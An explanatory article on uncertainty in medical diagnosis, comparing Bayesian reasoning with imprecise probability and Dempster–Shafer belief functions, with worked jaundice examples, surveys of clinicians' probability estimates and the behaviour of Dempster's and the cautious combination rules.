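# Imprecise Probability and Dempster–Shafer Theory in Medical Diagnosis

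## What does a Bayesian diagnosis need to know, and what can a single probability hide?

Medical diagnosis infers a patient's disease from symptoms, signs and test results. These findings seldom settle which disease the patient has, so a diagnosis is usually uncertain. The standard mathematical approach is Bayesian, which assigns each disease a probability and uses Bayes' theorem to revise it as findings come in. Critics object that a probability of 50% looks the same whether it rests on data from thousands of patients or on a guess.

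Several families of methods are meant to keep that difference visible. *Handling of uncertainty in medical data using machine learning and probability theory* (Alizadehsani, Roshanzamir and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers from three decades and listed four of these families alongside Bayesian inference and computer simulation. Dempster–Shafer theory, also known as the theory of belief functions, can assign weight to a set of diagnoses without dividing it among them. Imprecise probability replaces the single number with an interval or a set of probability distributions. Rough classification sorts patients into those who certainly have a disease, those who certainly don't, and those whose recorded attributes cannot settle the question. Fuzzy methods grade how well a patient fits a vague category such as "high fever", which differs from the probability of a disease.

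### Bayes' theorem for one test

For one disease and one test, the calculation takes three numbers. The *base rate* is the probability of the disease before anyone considers the patient's findings; Bayesians call it the prior, and for a population it is the prevalence. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease who test positive. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease who test negative. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of disease after a positive result:

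$$P(\text{disease} \mid +) = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{base rate})}$$

If a disease has a base rate of 1%, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, then 100 of every 10,000 people have the disease and 90 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without it, 5% also test positive, which makes 495 false positives. So 90 of the 585 people who test positive have the disease, and the probability of disease after a positive result is about 15%. After a negative result it is about 0.1%, since only 10 of the 9,415 people who test negative have the disease.

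The same calculation is quicker in odds. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed finding if that hypothesis is true. For a positive test, the likelihood of disease is 0.90 and the likelihood of no disease is 0.05, so the likelihood ratio is 18. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 18 gives 18 to 99, which is again a probability of 15%.

A Bayesian diagnosis depends heavily on the base rate. With the same test, the probability of disease after a positive result is 1.8% if the base rate is 0.1%, and 67% if it is 10%. The base rate also depends on which people are counted. *ProbMedTOD* (2026) presents a dialogue system that uses a Bayesian model to take patients' histories, and compares that model with a reference version. This allowed a check of the links between diseases and symptoms, but not of the base rates, because the model's rates were for the general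 population, including healthy people, while the reference rates were for people who all had some disease.

### More than one finding

Patients often have many findings, and multiplying the likelihood ratios of those findings requires assuming *conditional independence*. Flügge, Zimmer and Petersohn (2019), in *Knowledge representation and diagnostic inference using Bayesian networks in the medical discourse*, define X and Y as independent given Z if, once Z is known, learning Y does not change the probability of X. In diagnosis, Z is typically the disease, so the result of one test must carry no information about the result of another among people who have the disease, and the same must hold among people who don't.

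Suppose the patient in the example has a second positive result, from a different test with the same sensitivity and specificity. If the two tests are conditionally independent, the odds rise to 324 to 99 and the probability to 77%. If both tests react to the same harmless substance in the blood and always agree, the second result adds no information and the probability stays at 15%. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, so a diagnostician can only tell which case applies by knowing how the tests' errors are related, which often nobody has measured.

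Without independence assumptions, a diagnosis involving 20 yes-or-no variables needs a full probability table with 2²⁰ entries, more than a million. A Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable depends directly on only a few others, needs far fewer. By the formula that Flügge and colleagues give, 20 variables with at most three direct influences each require no more than 160 numbers. That is manageable, but someone still has to supply them all, and experts often estimate the ones missing from the data.

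### Chance and lack of knowledge

Two physicians each put the probability of a disease at 50%. One has the records of 10,000 similar patients, of whom 5,000 had the disease. The other has no records and no idea. The first physician's uncertainty is due to chance: the frequency is well established, and more records of the same kind would not help to predict the next patient. The technical term is *aleatoric* uncertainty. The second physician's uncertainty is due to lack of knowledge, or *epistemic*, and data could reduce it. (In machine learning, as Alizadehsani and colleagues use the terms, aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data and epistemic uncertainty from the model.)

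If ten more patients arrive and all turn out to have the disease, the first physician's estimate moves from 50% to 50.05%, while the second physician's should change much more. The 50% figure alone does not show how far an estimate should move with new evidence.

Philosophers distinguish the *balance* of evidence, meaning which way it leans, from its *weight*, meaning how much of it there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the difference with economist Daniel Ellsberg's famous urn. It holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse, so no single probability distribution fits both.

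How much this proves is open to dispute. In some experiments, the pattern is less common than its reputation suggests, and one rival explanation is that people suspect whoever offers the bet of knowing something they don't. That suspicion has no obvious counterpart in diagnosis, where nobody sets the odds of disease. But the urn experiment shows at most that people treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. It doesn't settle whether a diagnostic method should. Bayesians can also reply that a probability distribution over the unknown frequency can represent the missing information that a single figure leaves out.

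### The principle of indifference

A Bayesian needs prior probabilities even where no data exist. The traditional way to assign them is the *principle of indifference*, which John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. It gives alternatives equal probabilities when there is no known reason to favour one over another.

In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Gordon and Shortliffe apply the theory to a patient with jaundice caused by blocked bile flow. They simplify the possible causes to hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. If each gets an equal share of the probability because there is no evidence to favor any of them, each gets 25%. But these numbers depend on how the causes are listed, even when nothing about the patient changes. If hepatitis is split into viral and drug-induced forms, each of the five entries gets 20%, so hepatitis as a whole rises to 40% while the other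 three causes fall to 20% each. If the list is shortened to "cancer" and "not cancer", cancer gets 50%. Gordon and Shortliffe object that giving equal shares confuses a lack of knowledge with "equal certainty". They would assign the whole weight to the set of four causes without dividing it among them.

Norton argues in *Problems for Probability* that we often can't defend the principle of indifference by applying it only to the finest list of possibilities, because no finest list exists or several compete. The colours of an unseen book cover, for example, form a continuous spectrum, and dividing it into equal steps of wavelength gives different probabilities from dividing it into equal steps of frequency. Diseases pose a similar problem, since medicine keeps subdividing them. Norton thinks the principle runs together two claims. Norton accepts as harmless the claim that reasons which don't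 distinguish two cases should not lead anyone to prefer either, but rejects the claim that the resulting state of mind must take the form of equal probabilities.

LIRICAL is a program that ranks rare genetic diseases from a patient's abnormalities and genome sequence. *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization* (Beckwith, Danis and colleagues, 2024) explains that its original version started every disease at the same probability, which is about 0.012% each with 8,297 diseases on the list. Bardet–Biedl syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, counts as 22 diseases in the classification the paper uses. The syndrome as a whole would therefore start with 22 times the probability of a disorder with a single entry, because of how geneticists subdivide it rather than how often patients have it.

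Beckwith and colleagues built an extension that raises the starting probability of any group of diseases the physician suspects. On 787 published cases, it moved the correct disease up the ranking at every strength of adjustment they tried. But they used the known diagnosis to choose the favoured group, so the simulation shows only that a correct hunch helps. They acknowledge that a wrong hunch can push the correct disease down.

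### How good are clinicians' estimates?

When data are missing, experienced clinicians may be able to estimate the probabilities. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) tested the accuracy of such estimates with a survey, reported in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. Between June 2018 and November 2019, 553 practitioners in US primary care completed it (290 resident physicians, 202 attending physicians and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants). They read four short cases and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel derived reference ranges from the literature. Each cell in the table gives the median estimate followed by the reference range, in percent.

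| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80 / 25–42 | 95 / 46–65 | 50 / 10–19 |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5 / 0.2–0.3 | 50 / 3–9 | 5 / below 0.05 |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise stress test | 10 / 1–4.4 | 70 / 2–11 | 5 / 0.43–2.5 |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20 / 0–1 | 80 / 0–8.3 | 5 / 0–0.11 |

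Every median is too high, and the answers varied widely. After a positive urine culture, the middle half ranged from 30% to 95%. Morgan and colleagues also calculated the likelihood ratio implied by each respondent's estimates before and after the test. The median was 9.0 for the urine culture, which matches the literature, but 21 for a positive stress test, where the correct value is between 2 and 2.7. So some respondents used the test result well but still gave a final estimate that was far off because their starting probability was far off. Errors in the starting probability appeared in all four cases.

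A fifth question gave all the numbers: a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The correct probability of disease after a positive result is 2%, but the median answer was 95%.

Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, reanalysed the survey and suggested, more charitably, that the high estimates may reflect the harm of missing a disease as well as its probability. That fits the pneumonia case, where 72.5% of respondents would have prescribed antibiotics even after a negative X-ray. It explains the answers to the fifth question much less well, because that question names no disease or treatment.

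Other groups found similar errors. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, interviewed 414 family physicians in Istanbul about six cases adapted from the American survey. Their estimates were too high in all six, and the median answer to the arithmetic question was again 95%. Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, found that only 11% of surgeons properly weighed a low base rate against a positive CT scan in a case about the scaphoid, a wrist bone.

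The reference values are also somewhat suspect. For the probability of pneumonia before the X-ray, the American panel settled on 25–42% and the Istanbul study on 5%. Differences between the two cases may explain part of that gap, but a physician who looked up the base rate could evidently find very different numbers depending on the source.

Better data seem to help. In *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan for the diagnosis of Pneumocystis*, researchers asked 25 physicians how common a fungal pneumonia was in patients with weakened immune systems, then showed them the study's results and asked again. Experts and non-experts both overestimated at first, but the median overestimate fell from 16 percentage points to 2 after they saw the results.

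Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, also gave Morgan's test to GPT-4, an OpenAI model of that year, running each case 100 times. It got the arithmetic question right and gave a median of 8% for breast cancer after a positive mammogram, inside the reference range. After a positive stress test, its median was 69%, and the middle half of its answers lay between 65% and 70%, although the correct figure was at most 11%. Such close agreement between answers can be mistaken for accuracy. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, found that the later o1-preview model performed similarly overall but came closer to the reference range on the stress test. Both models are now well behind the best.

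### Accuracy and calibration

Researchers usually compare diagnostic methods on two measures. The first, *accuracy*, is the share of patients whose top-ranked diagnosis is correct. Accuracy can mislead when a disease is rare. In the example with a 1% base rate, declaring all 10,000 people healthy is 99% accurate, while following the test is 95% accurate.

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a program is well calibrated, about 70% of the patients to whom it assigns a 70% probability of disease have the disease. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) uses a common measure of calibration, which sorts predictions into ten bands by confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. A method can be well calibrated without being useful. In a clinic where half the patients have a disease, a program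 that gives everyone 50% is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't.

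## How does a belief function represent ignorance about a diagnosis?

A belief function divides a total weight of 1 among single diagnoses and sets of diagnoses. Any weight that the evidence can't narrow down stays on the whole list of diagnoses. The two physicians who both put a disease at 50% therefore have different belief functions.

### Frames and masses

The list of possible diagnoses is called the *frame*, usually written Ω. Gordon and Shortliffe use a frame of four causes of jaundice: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. They assume that the patient has exactly one of these. But Denœux (2021) notes in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions* that a frame for someone's state of health might contain only the diseases known at the time and need extending later.

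A frame of four diagnoses has 16 subsets, counting the empty set and the frame itself. Some of them are clinical categories. Hepatitis and cirrhosis together make up *intrahepatic* cholestasis in this example, meaning that bile flow fails inside the liver. Gallstones and pancreatic cancer make up *extrahepatic* cholestasis, where the obstruction lies outside it. A *mass function* m gives every subset a number from 0 to 1, with nothing on the empty set and a total of 1:

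$$m(\emptyset) = 0, \qquad \sum_{A \subseteq \Omega} m(A) = 1$$

The mass m(A) is the weight that the evidence gives to the set of diagnoses A as a whole, and not to any smaller set within it. A mass of 0.6 on {hepatitis, cirrhosis} therefore supports the pair without assigning 0.3 to each. Later evidence might move all of it to either disease.

Physicians already reason about categories in this way. Gordon and Shortliffe describe a physician who is fairly sure that an intestinal bacterium caused an infection, and chooses two antibiotics on that basis, despite having no idea which bacterium it is. MYCIN, the Stanford expert system for infections that Shortliffe helped build, handled such evidence with rules that listed individual bacteria and scored each one separately. Gordon and Shortliffe concede that those scores rested more on guesswork than on solid data.

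### Belief and plausibility

Two sums turn the masses into an interval for any set of diagnoses A:

$$\text{Bel}(A) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq B \subseteq A} m(B), \qquad \text{Pl}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \emptyset} m(B) = 1 - \text{Bel}(\text{not } A)$$

The *belief* in A is the sum of the masses on sets inside A, since these sets imply A. The *plausibility* of A is the sum of the masses on sets that overlap A, since these are compatible with it. Any set that doesn't overlap A lies inside "not A", so the plausibility of A equals 1 minus the belief in "not A".

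Gordon and Shortliffe work through several single findings, three of which show how this behaves.

1. There is no evidence about the cause of the jaundice. All the mass goes to the frame, so m(Ω) = 1. This is the *vacuous* mass function.
2. A finding supports intrahepatic cholestasis to degree 0.6 but doesn't favour hepatitis over cirrhosis or the reverse. The mass is 0.6 on {hepatitis, cirrhosis} and 0.4 on Ω.
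3. A finding counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7. Evidence against hepatitis is evidence for the rest of the list, so the mass is 0.7 on {cirrhosis, gallstones, pancreatic cancer} and 0.3 on Ω.

The table gives the belief and plausibility that follow.

| Set of diagnoses | No evidence | 0.6 for intrahepatic | 0.7 against hepatitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Cirrhosis | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
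| Gallstones | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 1 |
| Hepatitis or cirrhosis | 0 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Gallstones or pancreatic cancer | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 1 |
| Anything but hepatitis | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |

In the middle column, the belief in gallstones is 0 because neither {hepatitis, cirrhosis} nor Ω lies inside {gallstones}. The plausibility is 0.4, the mass on Ω, because only Ω overlaps {gallstones}. For "hepatitis or cirrhosis", the belief is 0.6, the mass on {hepatitis, cirrhosis}. Ω overlaps this set too, so its 0.4 raises the plausibility to 1.

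The width of the interval is the mass that the evidence commits neither to A nor to "not A". Under the vacuous function, it is 1 for every set of diagnoses except the empty set and Ω. If all the mass is on single diagnoses, the width is 0 everywhere, because belief and plausibility are then equal and the belief function is an ordinary probability distribution. The physician with 10,000 records comes close to this case, with a mass of 0.5 on "disease", 0.5 on "no disease" and an interval from 0.5 to 0.5. The physician with no records has an interval from 0 to 1. The definitions alone don't determine how wide the interval should be for a physician with 20 records, which is a question for statistical inference.

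The interval for a disease can also be wide when there is evidence about it. In the middle column, hepatitis has the same interval as it had with no evidence, although the finding clearly bears on it. The four single-disease intervals also do not determine the interval for a group of diseases. If the masses were 0.2 on {hepatitis, cirrhosis}, 0.4 on those two plus gallstones and 0.4 on those two plus pancreatic cancer, all four intervals would stay the same, but the belief in an intrahepatic cause would be 0.2 instead of 0.6. A program that printed only one interval per disease would not show this difference.

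### Why 0.6 in favour is not 0.4 against

If the probability of an intrahepatic cause is 0.6, the probability of an extrahepatic cause must be 0.4. A belief function can give 0.6 support to an intrahepatic cause and none to an extrahepatic one. Gordon and Shortliffe regard this as an advantage, because a finding that partly favours a diagnosis need not partly oppose it.

Denœux, following Shafer, illustrates where a number like 0.6 could come from with a machine that sends true messages when it works and unpredictable ones when it is faulty. If the machine works with probability p, its message means what it appears to mean with probability p and means nothing with probability 1 − p.

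For example, suppose an ultrasound report points to an intrahepatic cause, and there is a 60% chance that the operator had a clear view, in which case the report is correct. Otherwise the view was so poor that the report is worthless. A worthless report isn't evidence for gallstones or cancer, so the remaining 0.4 goes to the whole frame. The model would be wrong if poor views tended to produce this report in patients with gallstones, because even a report based on a poor view would then carry information.

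Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, compares the two approaches with a murder case. A witness, reliable with probability 0.7, testifies that the killer is male. A Bayesian who starts at 50% for each sex gets

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$$

Smets gets a belief of 0.7 and a plausibility of 1 that the killer is male. A Bayesian gets a probability of 0.85, with the extra 0.15 coming from treating the killer as a random draw from a population that is half male. Smets leaves out the 0.15 because nobody chose the killer at random.

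The same arithmetic suggests that Gordon and Shortliffe are somewhat unfair to Bayesians when they write that Bayesians would give the leftover 0.4 to extrahepatic cholestasis. That is true of a Bayesian who reads 0.6 as the probability of an intrahepatic cause. But one who reads it as the reliability of the report, and starts from a base rate of 50%, gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 for an intrahepatic cause and 0.2 for an extrahepatic one. The two sides disagree about the 0.2 that the base rate contributes to the intrahepatic total. Smets's argument works better in a courtroom than in a hospital, because a hospital may well know what share of its jaundiced patients have an intrahepatic cause. A belief function can include that base rate as further evidence, but it doesn't require one.

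### Splitting a diagnosis in two

Under the principle of indifference, splitting hepatitis into viral and drug-induced forms made it more probable. The vacuous belief function avoids this. It puts all the mass on the four-member frame before the split and on the five-member frame afterward. The larger frame describes the same possibilities in more detail. Hepatitis is now a set of two members, but it still has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, as does pancreatic cancer.

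This also works for masses that aren't vacuous. The 0.6 on {hepatitis, cirrhosis} moves to {viral hepatitis, drug-induced hepatitis, cirrhosis}, and the belief in an intrahepatic cause remains 0.6. Shenoy and Shafer, in *Propagating Belief Functions with Local Computations*, call this step *vacuous extension*. The original function can be recovered from the extended one. Smets adds the condition that the split must be uninformative. If the physician also learns that a drug the patient takes often causes hepatitis, the masses should change to reflect this new evidence.

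Shortening the list is less safe. Reducing the frame to "cancer" and "not cancer", for example, loses the finding against hepatitis. That finding put 0.7 on cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer, a set that overlaps both new entries, so all the mass ends up on the whole frame. The frame also matters when a decision requires a single probability, because Smets's method divides each mass equally among the entries in its set.

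Smets has a more general argument for the vacuous function. Three propositions are written on slips of paper labelled A, B and C. Exactly one is true, and you don't know what any of them is. By symmetry, each should get the same belief, α. You also have no reason to believe "A or B" more or less than C, so "A or B" should get α as well. But the belief in "A or B" must be at least the belief in A plus the belief in B, which is 2α. So α must be 0, which gives the vacuous function. No probability distribution can meet both requirements, because equal probabilities would give each proposition one third and "A or B" two thirds.

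The second requirement is the weak point of Smets's argument. A Bayesian can reply that "A or B" covers two of the three slips, and that this is a good reason to believe it more than C. The argument will mostly persuade people who already doubt that the number of entries on a list is evidence. That doubt is easier to defend for diseases than for slips of paper, because the number of diseases depends on how finely medicine classifies them.

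### Where the theory came from

The mathematics originated in statistics. In *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, Dempster (1967) began with a set of possibilities whose probabilities are known and linked each one to a set of possible answers to another question. In the ultrasound example, "clear view" has probability 0.6 and leads to {hepatitis, cirrhosis}, while "poor view" has probability 0.4 and leads to the whole frame. The *lower probability* of an intrahepatic cause is the total probability of the views that guarantee one, which is 0.6. Its *upper probability* is the total probability of the views that allow one, which is 1. These equal its belief and plausibility.

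Glenn Shafer developed the idea into a general theory of evidence in his 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. The paper *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016) describes the 1976 book as having launched the Dempster–Shafer theory of belief functions.

An early application of belief functions to medicine was Philippe Smets's 1978 thesis, written in French, on a mathematical model of medical diagnosis. According to Smets, in *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty*, an annotated list of publications, the thesis contained the first definition of the generalised Bayesian theorem, a version of Bayes' theorem that can work without an informative base rate. A 1981 paper argued that diagnosis calls for fuzzy sets because disease categories have blurred boundaries, and for belief functions because clinicians are unsure whether a patient belongs to those categories.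 Smets later developed the *transferable belief model*, introduced under that name in 1988, and returned to diagnosis in a 1998 paper that also covers how to assess the beliefs.

The label "Dempster–Shafer" is newer than the theory. Smets traces it to Gordon and Shortliffe's 1984 chapter and thinks no version of the theory should be called that, because the label covers several theories in which the same formulas have different meanings.

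### What do the numbers mean?

Belief and plausibility can be read as bounds on an unknown probability. On this reading, there is a correct probability of an intrahepatic cause, but it is known only to lie between 0.6 and 1. Dempster's model is a special case in which the bounds come from known probabilities in another space.

In Shafer's 1976 book and in the transferable belief model, the 0.6 measures how strongly the evidence justifies believing in an intrahepatic cause, and the interval does not bound an unknown probability. Smets complains that Shafer's later papers blurred this distinction by returning to the language of probability bounds. Unlike the book, the transferable belief model allows mass on the empty set, which can indicate that pieces of evidence conflict or that the true diagnosis is missing from the frame. The model uses probabilities only when someone has to make a decision.

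Denœux also rejects the idea that belief functions are a theory of imprecise probabilities, but describes belief as the probability that the evidence *implies* the diagnosis. In the ultrasound example, this is the probability that the view was clear.

These readings can lead to different diagnoses. Suppose that, after the ultrasound, another test rules out hepatitis for certain. In the transferable belief model, the 0.6 on {hepatitis, cirrhosis} transfers to cirrhosis, the only member left, so the interval for cirrhosis is 0.6 to 1. On the other reading, one updates every probability distribution that fits the original bounds. One of these gives hepatitis 0.6, gallstones 0.4 and cirrhosis 0. Cirrhosis still has probability 0 after this distribution is updated, so the lower bound is 0 and the interval for cirrhosis is 0 to 1.

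The 0.6 should be kept only if ruling out hepatitis doesn't make the ultrasound report less credible. If nearly all patients with a correct report of this kind have hepatitis, a patient without hepatitis probably had one of the worthless reports. The bounds allow for this possibility, which the transfer leaves out, but they give the physician no information about cirrhosis. A clinician can't choose between the two intervals without knowing which interpretation the software uses.

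### The cost of using sets

A frame of n diagnoses has 2ⁿ subsets. A Bayesian model of 20 mutually exclusive diagnoses needs 19 probabilities, since the last follows from the others, whereas a mass function on the same frame may need more than a million numbers. A frame of 600 diseases, roughly the number in the INTERNIST expert system, has about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ subsets.

That still assumes that each patient has only one disease. To allow for any combination of diseases, the frame itself would need 2⁶⁰⁰ entries and would have 2 to the power 2⁶⁰⁰ subsets. Gordon and Shortliffe call the computational implications "harrowing". They prefer to divide the diseases into groups whose members exclude one another and treat each group as a separate frame, much as INTERNIST did before it compared diagnoses.

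The worst case is rarely necessary. Each of the jaundice findings above put mass on only one set besides the frame, so two numbers describe it. The number of sets grows when a program combines many findings, because the overlaps between existing sets become new sets.

A disease hierarchy limits how many sets matter. For jaundice, the useful categories form a tree with the whole frame at the top, intrahepatic and extrahepatic cholestasis below it, and the four diseases at the bottom. The tree contains only 7 of the 15 non-empty subsets of the four diseases. If every category in a tree splits into at least two, n diseases need at most 2n − 1 sets, so 20 diseases need at most 39 and 600 need at most 1,199.

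The tree doesn't solve the problem by itself, because evidence can point to sets of diseases that aren't in it, such as "anything but hepatitis" or, when the evidence is against both hepatitis and gallstones, {cirrhosis, pancreatic cancer}. Shenoy and Shafer describe a method by Shafer and Logan that handles such sets when each finding supports or opposes one category in the tree. The program first works up the tree, using the evidence about each category's members to calculate the support for and against that category. It then works back down to apply evidence from other branches to each disease, and finally computes the totals. Each step involves only one category and its immediate subdivisions, but the resulting beliefs for the categories in the tree are the same as those from the full calculation. The method is fast as long as no category has too many immediate subdivisions.

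However, the method can only use findings that support or oppose a category in the tree. A finding that supports hepatitis and gallstones equally, and nothing else, does neither, because the jaundice tree has no category for that pair or for the remaining diagnoses. Someone would have to redraw the tree or describe the finding less exactly.

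## How does Dempster's rule combine findings, and what happens when they conflict?

Dempster's rule combines two mass functions on the same frame into one, provided that they come from independent sources. It multiplies each mass in one function by each mass in the other and gives the product to the diagnoses that the two sets share. If some pairs of sets share no diagnosis, the rule discards their products and rescales the rest so that the total is 1 again. For any non-empty set of diagnoses A:

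$$(m_1 \oplus m_2)(A) = \frac{1}{1-\kappa} \sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C), \qquad \kappa = \sum_{B \cap C = \emptyset} m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

The discarded total, κ, is the *conflict* between the two mass functions.

### Three findings in one patient

Gordon and Shortliffe apply the rule to their jaundice patient. One finding assigns a mass of 0.6 to {hepatitis, cirrhosis}, and another counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7. Each cell in the table shows the diagnoses shared by its row and column and the product of their masses.

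| | {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer} 0.7 | Ω 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **{hepatitis, cirrhosis} 0.6** | {cirrhosis} 0.42 | {hepatitis, cirrhosis} 0.18 |
| **Ω 0.4** | {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer} 0.28 | Ω 0.12 |

Every pair overlaps, so there is no conflict and nothing to rescale. The belief in cirrhosis is now 0.42, although neither finding alone gave it any.

The multiplication makes sense if each mass is the probability that a finding is sound. If the finding for an intrahepatic cause is sound with probability 0.6, the finding against hepatitis is sound with probability 0.7, and the two are independent, then both are sound with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. When both are sound, cirrhosis is the only diagnosis that fits.

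A third finding supports hepatitis to degree 0.8. Combining it with the previous result gives:

| | {hepatitis} 0.8 | Ω 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **{cirrhosis} 0.42** | conflict 0.336 | {cirrhosis} 0.084 |
| **{hepatitis, cirrhosis} 0.18** | {hepatitis} 0.144 | {hepatitis, cirrhosis} 0.036 |
| **{cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer} 0.28** | conflict 0.224 | {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer} 0.056 |
| **Ω 0.12** | {hepatitis} 0.096 | Ω 0.024 |

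The conflict is 0.336 + 0.224 = 0.56. The other masses add up to 0.44, and dividing each by 0.44 gives 0.545 for hepatitis, 0.191 for cirrhosis, 0.082 for {hepatitis, cirrhosis}, 0.127 for {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer} and 0.055 for Ω. The belief in hepatitis is therefore about 0.55. The plausibility of hepatitis also includes the masses on {hepatitis, cirrhosis} and Ω, so it is about 0.68.

The rescaling is the same step as in conditional probability. The finding for hepatitis and the finding against it can't both be sound, so we remove the probability initially given to that case, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which leaves 0.44. The case where only the finding for hepatitis is sound had probability 0.24, which rescales to 0.24 / 0.44 ≈ 0.545.

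Oddly, the 0.6 for an intrahepatic cause has no effect on the interval for hepatitis, which is 0.55 to 0.68 with or without it. It lowers the plausibility of gallstones from 0.45 to 0.18 and raises the belief in cirrhosis from 0 to 0.19. In a Bayesian calculation, a finding that is more common in hepatitis and cirrhosis than in the other two diseases would also make hepatitis more probable.

The order of the findings does not affect the result. MYCIN and its successors also combined evidence for and against a diagnosis, but into a single score. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the revised formula for these systems, by which 0.8 for hepatitis and 0.7 against it combine to 0.1 / 0.3, or 0.33. That score does not show whether the evidence is weak, or strong but contradictory.

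Better information could give a probability outside the interval from 0.55 to 0.68. Xu, Yang and Wang (2025) show this in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again* with two hypotheses and two pieces of evidence. One piece of evidence assigns 0.8 to the first hypothesis and 0.1 to the second, and leaves 0.1 undivided between them. The other assigns 0.6 and 0.2, and leaves 0.2 undivided. Dempster's rule gives the first hypothesis an interval from 0.897 to 0.923. But if all the undivided mass had gone to the first hypothesis before the combination, the result would have been 0.973, well above the interval's upper bound.

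### When are two sources independent?

Dempster's rule requires findings to be independent, in the sense that whether one is misleading has no bearing on whether the other is. Independent findings can still be related. For example, two good tests for hepatitis will both tend to be positive in patients who have it. The requirement resembles the conditional independence that Bayesians need when they multiply likelihood ratios.

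Daniel's *Several Notes on Belief Combination* gives the example of a physician who takes two identical X-rays in one session in case one is blurred. The two X-rays count as one piece of evidence, whereas an X-ray and a laboratory test may count as two. Daniel also warns against inferring dependence from agreement. An anonymous reviewer made this mistake, wanting to rule out Dempster's rule because two mass functions had the same numbers, but two sound and unrelated tests often agree.

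Opinions are harder to classify as independent or dependent. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, recalls that Dempster wrote that the opinions of people with overlapping experience are not independent sources. For example, two specialists who trained at the same hospital may make the same mistakes. A program that combines a scan reading with the patient's records has a similar problem if the radiologist read the records first.

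Suppose nausea and loss of appetite each support hepatitis to degree 0.5. Dempster's rule combines them into

$$1 - (1-0.5)(1-0.5) = 0.75$$

and five such symptoms would give 0.97. But people who feel sick usually don't want to eat. If the nausea comes from a stomach infection, the loss of appetite probably does too, and both symptoms mislead for the same reason. The second symptom then adds almost nothing, and the belief should stay close to 0.5.

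The two figures of 0.5 can't settle how much to add. Tammet and colleagues point out that the probability of at least one of two events lies anywhere between the larger of their probabilities and their sum (or 1, if the sum is larger). Here that means between 0.5 and 1. They describe a reasoning program that records which uncertain premises each argument uses and counts shared premises once. If both symptoms are evidence of hepatitis only when they come from the liver, and the probability of that is 0.6, the combined support is

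$$0.5 + 0.5 - \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.6} \approx 0.58$$

This is much closer to 0.5 than to 0.75. The method requires someone to identify the shared premise and estimate its probability. With three or more arguments, knowing how much each pair overlaps isn't enough.

Base rates can cause double counting too. In another example from Xu and colleagues, a hypothesis has a base rate of 20%, and three independent observations, taken separately, put its probability at 10%, 50% and 60%. Raising the probability from 20% to 50% takes strong evidence, and the correct combined probability is 73%. Combining the three probabilities directly with Dempster's rule gives 14%, because each already includes the low base rate, which is therefore counted three times. A clinic that pooled three specialists' final opinions this way could make the same error.

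### The cautious rule

Denœux proposed the *cautious rule* for sources that are reliable but may overlap. In the simplest case, each finding supports the same set of diagnoses and leaves the rest of its mass uncommitted, on Ω. Dempster's rule multiplies the two uncommitted masses, whereas the cautious rule keeps the smaller one. For nausea and loss of appetite, the uncommitted mass is 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the belief in hepatitis stays at 0.5. If one symptom had supported hepatitis with a mass of 0.6, the belief would be 0.6.

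For more complicated mass functions, the program first breaks each one into simple pieces of this kind, with one weight for every set of diagnoses. It then takes the smaller of the two functions' weights for each set and puts the pieces back together. Some pieces may have weights above 1, which Smets interpreted as reasons *not* to believe something. The method works only if both functions have some mass on Ω.

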